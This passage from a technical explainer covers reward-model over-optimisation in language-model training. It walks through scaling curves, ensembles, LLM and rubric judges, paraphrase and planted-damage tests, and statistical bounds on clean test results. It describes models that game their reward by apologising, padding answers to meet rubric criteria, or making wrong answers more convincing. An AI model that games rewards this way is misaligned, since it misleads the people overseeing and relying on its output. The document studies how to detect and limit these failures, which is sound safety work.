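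Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at distance $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ and the score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mislabels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d = 0$, so $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the score there is $\beta d^*$.

For example, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they give curves with the same general pattern as the real ones.

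| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Quality, best-of-n | Quality, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 54.6 | out of reach | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |

A tester who stopped at n = 16 would measure a quality of 0.90 and see no decline. At 16 nats, best-of-n would have lost all its gains, while reinforcement learning would still be improving the model.

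Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve a model and to over-optimise it, so they warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a model add a lot of KL without affecting either score, while a well-aimed change that adds little KL can alter its behaviour a lot. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Both this plot and the plot against KL are worth making.

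Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted new results well up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula in their setting, which used one family of models and one kind of task. They report visually similar results in one other setting.

#### What the gold score leaves out

A gold reward model can also be wrong. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected with n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the selected answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, even though a sponge is the riddle's standard answer.

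The example also shows why curves should be averaged over many prompts. The gold score on this riddle rose, fell and rose again, and only the averages were smooth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure over-optimisation caused by a mismatch between the gold score and what people want. Real reward models may also share more errors with human raters, or with each other, than the synthetic ones do.

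### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. Then the expected quality at a proxy score of $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\,|\,X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variances, quality rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. The gap between proxy score and quality widens, but quality never falls.

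Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse among the highest-scoring outputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They think such errors mostly determine $\beta$, while ordinary noise mostly lowers $\alpha$. If the gap between proxy and quality widens while quality is still rising, the proxy may only be noisy, in which case more optimisation still helps. Falling quality is much better evidence of a spurious optimum.

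Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so their curves fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Guessing would give a validation loss of 0.693, and four passes over 2,000 comparisons barely reduced the loss, from 0.686 to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

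### What later work confirmed and changed

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Rafailov and others on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Quality declined in much the same way at higher KL, in some cases before the model had completed one pass through the training data.

Not every faulty proxy makes the true score rise and then fall. A proxy that differs from the true score only by a constant causes no decline. Wahi lists other possible curve shapes from the 2025 work on inference-time reward hacking, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by a recovery. A tester should therefore plot the measured points before fitting either of Gao's formulas.

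Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model partway should delay the fall in quality. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\ln k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the early rounds help most. This assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. According to Wang and colleagues, later experiments by Wolf and others found that retraining slows over-optimisation and that each round helps less than the one before.

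Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. Training ended closer to the starting model, but the gold score was no better than training without the penalty achieved at the same distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Raychev and colleagues found that weakening the corresponding penalty in DPO from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak quality rating from 357 to 1,122. The length of their runs, only about 260 steps, helps explain this, because a weaker penalty lets a model move further in that time. The runs may have ended before over-optimisation set in.

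The effect of the language model's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and quality peaked at almost the same KL for both. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter model at about step 320, while two smaller models were still near their peaks when training ended at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues compared steps rather than KL, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a stopping point chosen by testing a small model may not suit a larger one.

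### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model's quality

Recording a curve takes a whole training run, so developers would like to predict the result from a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy predicted the result of best-of-n moderately well and the result of PPO less well. Their figures for separate subjects are less encouraging. In mathematics, the rank correlation between accuracy and the optimised model's performance was 0.610 for best-of-n but only 0.145 for PPO. In code, it was 0.717 for best-of-n and 0.527 for PPO.

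They also tested ways to make accuracy more informative. Taking the test responses from the language model they later optimised did not consistently help, but using more responses per prompt did, even when the total number of responses or the labelling budget stayed the same. For PPO, the correlation weakened as they rewrote more of the test prompts, so a developer should test accuracy on prompts close to those used in training.

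Scores on RewardBench 2 were also only a rough guide to PPO results, and more recent work has found a case where higher reward model accuracy went with worse results.

#### Judges that reason before they answer

Wang and colleagues mention that judges that write out their reasoning do better on validation pairs than judges that don't, but often do worse once they are used for training. The experiments they describe match those of Raychev and colleagues, whose paper gives the details.

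Raychev and colleagues worked with generative reward models, language models that read two responses and write which is better. Their gold judge was a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time. They used its labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to give just the verdict, while "thinking" judges were trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning first.

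They used each judge to train a story-writing model. At every step the model wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and a DPO update made the model more likely to write stories like it. The gold judge then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

The thinking judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average difference was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Models trained with thinking judges also lost more after their peaks, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for models trained with answer-only judges.

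A similar reversal occurred during the training of a single thinking judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better story writer. A developer who selected the checkpoint by accuracy would have picked the worse one for training the writer.

These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. The gold judge was itself an answer-only model, so it may have scored stories higher when they came from models trained with similar judges. A different, larger Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the answer-only side in 42, about what chance would give. The uncertainty ranges for the original differences also included zero in three of the eight comparisons.

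The experiment is still a good reason to measure the curve directly. Accuracy and final quality were both measured against the gold judge's labels, yet they gave different rankings.

### The same defect under different optimisers

A curve for one optimisation method may not predict what happens under another. Wahi's example with five possible outputs shows why. It uses two faulty proxies, one that overrates rare outputs and one that overrates the most common output.

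| Output | Probability at the start | True quality | Proxy that overrates rare outputs | Proxy that overrates the common output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting model's average quality is 0.3085. Wahi models training as the distribution that best trades off proxy score against KL, and he models selection as best-of-n. He models prompt revision with a restricted family of distributions that can shift probability only along one fixed direction, from a towards e or back.

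With the proxy that overrates rare outputs, best-of-n improves quality at first, because c, the best output, usually beats a and b, while d and e are rarely sampled. Quality peaks at 0.68 when n = 8. By n = 64 it has fallen to about 0.35, because the sample now usually contains d or e, and by n = 100 it is below its starting value. Training also raises quality at first, to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Prompt revision ends at 0.60, because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on e.

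With the proxy that overrates the common output, no amount of selection is safe. Output a is worthless and makes up half of all samples, so quality falls to 0.18 at n = 2 and 0.05 at n = 4. Training also lowers quality. Prompt revision ends at a quality of 0.04, so the restriction that protected it from a rare defect does not protect it from one close to the starting point.

We can't rank the three methods by risk from this example, because the final values depend on how far Wahi chose to push each one, and real prompts may not behave like his restricted family. But prompt revision can exploit a scoring defect. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

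The location of a defect also limits what a cap on KL can guarantee. In another of Wahi's examples, moving 0.28 nats away from an overrated output does no harm, while moving 0.013 nats towards it increases the proxy's average error. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width $M$, optimisation can change the average error by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. With $M = 1$, the bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats but 0.96 at the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, so it is useful only when the model has hardly moved.

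### Warning signs during training

A real training run has no gold score to plot, and people can judge only a few checkpoints. Some measurements take less work than human judgment and can help developers decide when to stop and read the outputs.

The proxy score is little help in detecting when quality starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it kept rising while the gold score fell. Waiting for it to level off is no safer, since quality can start to decline long before then. A large KL divergence from the starting model doesn't prove that quality has fallen either. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) kept updating a reward model during training. Their language model moved further from its starting point than one trained with a fixed reward model, but it also won more comparisons in standard tests.

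Repetition is easier to spot, as it was with BLEURT's hotel reviews. Raychev and colleagues examined stories from one of their answer-only runs at the point where the gold judge rated them highest, and found that 94% began with the same line. Counting opening lines would have revealed this problem, which the gold rating didn't reflect.

Huang and colleagues describe a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model began apologising because this raised its reward, and training collapsed. They suggest that such behaviour also leaves traces in the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

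To test this, for each of 100 prompts, they sorted by hand 16 responses from training into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They ran each response through Llama 3 8B, averaged the final layer's hidden states across tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of responses. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the groups. They don't say whether any of these responses came from the run with the apologies.

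A developer could keep a set of responses that people have confirmed as normal and regularly measure how similar new responses are to them. If the average similarity drops from around 0.75 towards 0.45, someone should read the latest responses. Huang and colleagues did not test such an alarm, and the averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. If every exploiting response contains an apology, counting apologies would work just as well. The method would be more valuable if it could detect an exploit that nobody had thought to count, but this has not been shown.

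Huang and colleagues found that the same response produces quite different hidden states at different stages of training, so the similarity could drop merely because the language model has changed. Computing all the hidden states with one frozen copy of the model would avoid this.

When the score depends on stored answers, Wahi suggests adding a few test cases whose recorded answer is deliberately inappropriate. Honest work should almost never produce that answer, so a system that gives it may have found a way to read the stored answers. A match could still be a coincidence or a bug, so it needs investigation before anyone draws a conclusion. These cases also have to stay out of the main quality measure, because including them would reward the system for giving the inappropriate answers.

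## Judging quality when there is no ground truth

Detecting a spurious optimum requires judging that a high-scoring answer is bad. In synthetic experiments, researchers make this judgement with a gold reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. A developer who wants good medical advice or good stories has no such model, and four features of open-ended goals make it hard to find a substitute.

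A prompt can have many good answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of the same size to judge summaries of Reddit posts. All were about 69% accurate on held-out pairs. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Some of those choices must be errors, but we would also expect disagreement if several of the summaries were about equally good.

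Human annotators usually agree on which answer is better 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). If each pair has a better answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$, two annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. 75% agreement then means that a single annotator is right about 85% of the time, and 60% agreement means about 72%.

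The accepted answer may be wrong or mediocre. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares 32 language models with human labels on three sets of questions about how sentences relate. On one set, all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items. Either those labels are doubtful or the models share an error, and we can't determine which from the counts alone. Reference answers have the same problem. The developers of the translation metric MetricX-24 replaced one set of references because they knew it was poor.

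Finally, an optimised answer may really be better than the reference, as a contrast-enhanced picture can be under the image metric VIF. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a language model trained on written criteria for good writing. Two other language models, which did not see the criteria, then compared its texts with the untrained model's. One never preferred the untrained model's text, and the other preferred it in 1.4% of pairs. A tester who treated every answer that scored above the reference as a fault could have rejected a reward that worked.

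### A second reward model or an ensemble

A second reward model is an easy way to check the first, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. When one of the resulting reward models selected the best of n answers, models from other pretraining runs scored the selected answers much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run gave higher scores than those from other runs, so they were weaker checks. Larger models didn't close this gap.

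An ensemble combines several reward models into one score. It can take their average, their minimum, or an average with a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y) = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Suppose five models score a bad answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and all score a decent answer 0.5. The bad answer has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so averaging selects it. Its scores have a variance of 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its penalised score is $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$, and the decent answer wins. The decent answer also wins if each answer is judged by its minimum score. If the fifth model had made the same mistake as the others and given the bad answer a 2, all three rules would have selected the bad answer.

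The minimum can also depend on something unrelated to quality, because preference training determines a model's scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Say one model scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 11 and 12. The minima are 2 and 1, so A wins. Subtracting 12 from both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minima become −1 and 0, so B wins. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

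Coste and colleagues report the most favourable results for ensembles. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training pairs, flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement, and trained five small reward models on these pairs. Gold quality did not decline when they selected among up to 12,500 answers using either the lowest of the five scores or a penalty for disagreement between them. Final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

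With real human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles beat single reward models but did not end reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too long when it measured summary quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble shared these preferences. The results probably differ from Coste's partly because the label errors were different. Randomly flipped labels contain no consistent bias for five reward models to learn, but if raters tend to prefer long answers, all five will learn that preference.

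The most useful ensembles also need the most compute. Coste's ensembles needed only five rounds of fine-tuning, while the better ensembles in Eisenstein's experiments needed five pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less compute, such as one network with several output layers, small LoRA add-ons to a shared network, and a single model whose weights are the average of several others. In the first two, the ensemble members share most of the network, which probably makes them more likely to make the same errors.

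Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In their synthetic test of Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement about each answer and the answer's gold score. It was −0.05 on samples from the starting model and −0.70 on answers from Adv-RM. A large disagreement is therefore a good reason to read an answer, but penalizing every small disagreement may mostly add noise to training. Because Adv-RM selects its answers for disagreement, the −0.70 may not hold for the odd answers that ordinary training produces.

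### Language models as judges

A large general-purpose language model can judge kinds of answers that were absent from a small reward model's training data, but it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token. They could afford to use the stronger judge only for checks every 20 training steps.

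The verdict can depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the reward model Skywork by swapping synonyms, people confirmed about 20% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% and Llama 405B confirmed 2%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an even larger gap. After a model was trained on science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90%. A developer using only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion without seeing the disagreement.

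Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes on pairs with trusted labels. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would give an equally stable average is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

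The main panel had ten judges: five small open models, each used with two prompt styles. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The table compares other panels on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
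| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still the most accurate, so a panel can be useful even if it is equivalent to fewer independent judges, but its unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

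Wrong labels could inflate these correlations, because judges that answer a mislabelled pair correctly are all marked wrong. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for the ten-judge panel, the average correlation hardly changed. But that panel was right only 63% of the time. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a much larger share of the apparent errors.

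According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates models that are more accurate than itself. If training makes a model better than its judge, the judge may mark real improvements as errors, and the tester may report a spurious optimum that isn't there.

### Human raters

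Human raters are slow and expensive, and their errors make small differences hard to detect. Suppose one model gives the better answer to 60% of prompts. If raters recognise the better answer 85% of the time, the model wins only 57% of comparisons, because 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.57. With perfect raters, its win rate would be two standard errors above 50% after about 100 comparisons. With raters who are right 85% of the time, this takes about 200 comparisons, and with raters who are right 72% of the time, about 500.

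Bukharin and colleagues used 50 samples per method to show Adv-RM's large lead, but 50 would be far too few to detect a slight decline during training. More raters per pair would reduce random mistakes, but they would not remove a bias that most raters share or settle a disagreement between people who want different things from an answer.

Training a language model on human approval can also raise raters' error rate, because the model may learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

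### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for an answer, such as "tells the parent when to seek urgent care". A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric makes the score easier to inspect, but someone has to write good criteria for each prompt.

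Training can over-optimise a rubric just as it over-optimises a reward model. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. They point out that a judge with a fixed bias could shift its curve up or down but couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions, though they acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the trained model changes could.

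To counter this, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion counted toward the reward every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine, though one of the medical runs showed no gain.

#### When the judge is wrong and when the rubric is

A high rubric score for a bad answer can come from a judge that misapplies the criteria or from criteria that omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and calculated the share that three stronger language models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge on medical prompts, this share rose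 from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other training judge, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or were merely on the same topic as the criterion.

To find what the rubric left out, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare the answers a model gave before and after it was trained with the accurate judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This fits the rubric's weighting. About 90% of the weight was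 for including something, so a model could raise its score by adding material even if some of it was wrong or irrelevant.

They also tested a warning signal that uses no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers became when they removed the rubric. A small difference means the model already follows the rubric without seeing it. In four training runs, this signal correlated at 0.91 or higher with the three-model panel's rubric score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the panel's score was also based on the rubric, so the signal could miss anything the rubric omits.

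#### How adding up criteria hides a serious omission

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to how the score combines criteria. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, one for telling a parent to seek urgent care and four for minor tips. An answer with the urgent advice and one tip scores 2 out of 5. An answer with all four tips but no urgent advice scores 4 out of 5, even though the judge made no mistake and the rubric includes the most important point.

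In an experiment with Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics, training raised the share of ordinary criteria that the answers met from 26.6% to 32.1%. But the score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

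The researchers then grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of what training had lost, without changing the wording of any criterion. Rewriting each group as one requirement, with a condition that voids it, raised the score to 36.8. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% barely helped. The method of adding up criteria therefore causes some of the damage, but most of the loss remained, and omissions of the kind that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could explain much of the rest. The exact figures also depend on the language model that applied the physicians' criteria.

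A cheaper rubric judge isn't necessarily an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised decision model and found that language-model judges also made nearly all of its confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters could explain some of these shared errors, since the "correct" label is uncertain where raters are split.

### Tests that need no best answer

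A tester can change an answer or its prompt in a way that has a predictable effect on quality, without having to judge which answer is best.

#### Rewording

A reward model's score should barely change when an edit preserves an answer's meaning. For example, one prompt in reWordBench, the set of edit tests by Wu and colleagues, asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The good answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the bad one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", which names three. After paraphrasing, the good answer becomes "Shark and dolphin", and the bad one still lists the same three animals.

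Suppose a reward model scores the original good answer 1.2 and the original bad one 0.4, but scores their paraphrases 0.9 and 1.1. The preference has flipped, and under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that the good answer wins has fallen from 69% to 45%. At least one of the two rankings is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the ideal answer.

The table shows how a conventionally trained reward model did on reWordBench. Choosing at random would give 50%.

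| Kind of prompt | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after the changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Harder conversation | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Leading reward models had similar trouble. Of the seven that output a numerical score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 kinds of change. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly, so it's worth reading a sample of the pairs whose ranking flipped before attributing the flips to the reward model. Passing the test doesn't show that a reward model judges quality well, because one that gave every answer the same score would score the same after any rewording.

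#### Planted damage

Removing the most important sentence from a good answer, or adding a harmful one, should lower its score. The original only has to be better than its damaged copy, not the best answer possible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the results of this test on 300 clinical answers from the untrained model. The table shows the average change in reward, in points, for the ordinary rubric and the rewritten groups.

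| Change to the answer | Ordinary rubric | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under the ordinary rubric, deleting the key recommendation changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Naming an extra item raised the reward by more than the deletion lowered it. The test therefore showed, before any training, much of what the model would later learn to do.

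The paraphrase row is an important control because a fall in score means little unless it is clearly larger than the changes that harmless edits cause. For example, the translation metric COMET's penalty for a wrong digit was not clearly larger than its score changes for harmless edits.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar test for rubric judges, which deletes the passage that earned credit on a criterion and has the judge score that criterion again. In some cases the judge still gave credit. Such an error can reverse the effect of training on an answer. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first is above the average of 0.525, so training makes it more likely. If 0.2 of its score was for something it doesn't contain, its correct score is 0.4 and the correct average is 0.475, so training should make it less likely.

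#### Exchanging prompts

A good answer to one prompt should seldom do well on an unrelated one. If $a$ and $b$ are good answers to prompts $A$ and $B$, the tester checks that

$$r(A,a) > r(A,b) \quad\text{and}\quad r(B,b) > r(B,a).$$

As with the bar set by a reference answer, each comparison has to stay within one prompt.

Ordinary answers make the test too easy, since none of them fooled the target reward model in the control by Bukharin and colleagues. The texts that have scored well almost everywhere, such as BLEURT's hotel review and the empty opening "Thought process:", came from training runs. A tester should therefore take the highest-scoring answers from a search or a training run, swap them between prompts, and count the unrelated prompts on which each one beats that prompt's reference answer. A few texts, such as a request for more detail, do suit many prompts, so a person should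 check the winners before counting them as faults.

### Mathematics and other checkable tasks as a stand-in

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a tester can find high-scoring wrong answers without asking anyone's opinion. Tiwari and colleagues found high rewards for wrong answers to competition problems this way. A tester can do much the same for programs that have tests and questions that have short factual answers.

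Even when a final answer can be checked, the check covers only part of the goal. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding a correct final answer encourages a model to guess, or to invent reasoning that leads to it. Someone who wants a trustworthy proof still has to judge its steps.

Results from mathematics also don't necessarily carry over to other tasks. On reWordBench, the reward model in the table lost the most accuracy on reasoning prompts when Wu and colleagues applied all the changes, but the least on those prompts when they only paraphrased. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than twice as much on safety prompts, which a tester who tried only mathematics and code would have missed. The effect of rubric training varied even more between subjects. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on separate criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue,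 but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Judges can look more dependable on mathematics too. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring shared errors led to a falsely confident conclusion in up to 28% of comparisons on prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, but in at most 2% on mathematics. Judges' errors may be less harmful in mathematics, or those comparisons may just have been farther from the threshold for significance.

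There is some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, using open-ended conversations with no dedicated mathematics or code. When the inputs were changed, this model lost 15.8 points of accuracy on reasoning prompts, compared with 20.7 for a conventional model. It also lost less on safety prompts, 5.8 points compared with 9.2, but only because it started from a lower accuracy. After the changes, it was right on 73.1% of safety prompts, compared with 75.3% for the conventional model.

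Test results from checkable tasks are easier to extend to open-ended tasks when they reveal a fault than when they don't. A fault shows that the search can find at least one, and the tester can check for the same fault in open-ended tasks. For example, if a confident opening raises the scores of wrong mathematical answers, the tester can add that opening to open-ended answers and see whether their scores rise too.

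Passing a test on tasks with checkable answers supports a conclusion about open-ended tasks only if both use the same reward model and optimisation method, under similar optimisation pressure. Rewording answers, deliberately damaging them and swapping their prompts should also give similar results on both kinds of task. Even then, the pass covers only faults that can occur in both. Algebra problems can't show whether a reward model rewards flattery, or a medical answer that buries an urgent referral under pages of advice.

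Open-ended prompts with some checkable requirements come closer to the real goal. A request for two ocean animals has many good answers, but a program can count the animals. It could also check the dates and prices in a travel plan, or compare the names and numbers in a summary with the source. If answers start to fail these checks while their reward rises, the tester has found a real fault without deciding which answer is best. If the answers keep passing, someone still has to judge whatever the program can't check.

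## What a clean result shows, and testing again after a repair

One bad answer that outscores its reference answer proves that the reward model ranks that pair wrongly. A clean result is evidence only that the search used finds no such answers on prompts like the ones in the test. That evidence is stronger with more prompts and a better search.

### What zero failures on 100 prompts rules out

Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts at random, runs the same search on each, and finds no failures. If the search would succeed on a share $p$ of all such prompts, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

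$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

A failure rate of 3% or more would produce at least one failure in 100 prompts at least 95% of the time. If none of $n$ prompts fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A single failure in 100 prompts raises the bound to about 4.7%.

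Several responses to one prompt don't count as separate tests, because a fault may depend on the prompt. If 5% of prompts trigger a fault in every response, a thousand responses to ten prompts would miss it 60% of the time, while one response to each of a thousand prompts would almost certainly reveal it. Extra responses make the search on each prompt more thorough, but with only ten prompts, the upper bound on the share that trigger a fault is still 26%. Prompts can also duplicate one another, so a hundred prompts made from ten templates may be little better than ten.

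Human judges who overlook failures also weaken the bound. If they recognise 85% of the bad answers, the 3% bound rises to about 3.5%, and if they recognise only half, it rises to about 6%.

The bound also covers only failures that this search would find. If every prompt had a bad answer that outscored the reference, but the search found it on only one prompt in a hundred, a test on 100 prompts would still come back clean 37% of the time. To learn how much a search misses, a tester can plant a fault, for example by training a copy of the reward model to favour apologies, and count how often the search finds it. If the search finds the fault on 60% of prompts, a clean result on 100 prompts puts an upper bound of about 5% on the share of prompts with a fault that is equally easy to find. Faults that are harder to find could be much more common.

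### Low average error can leave high regret

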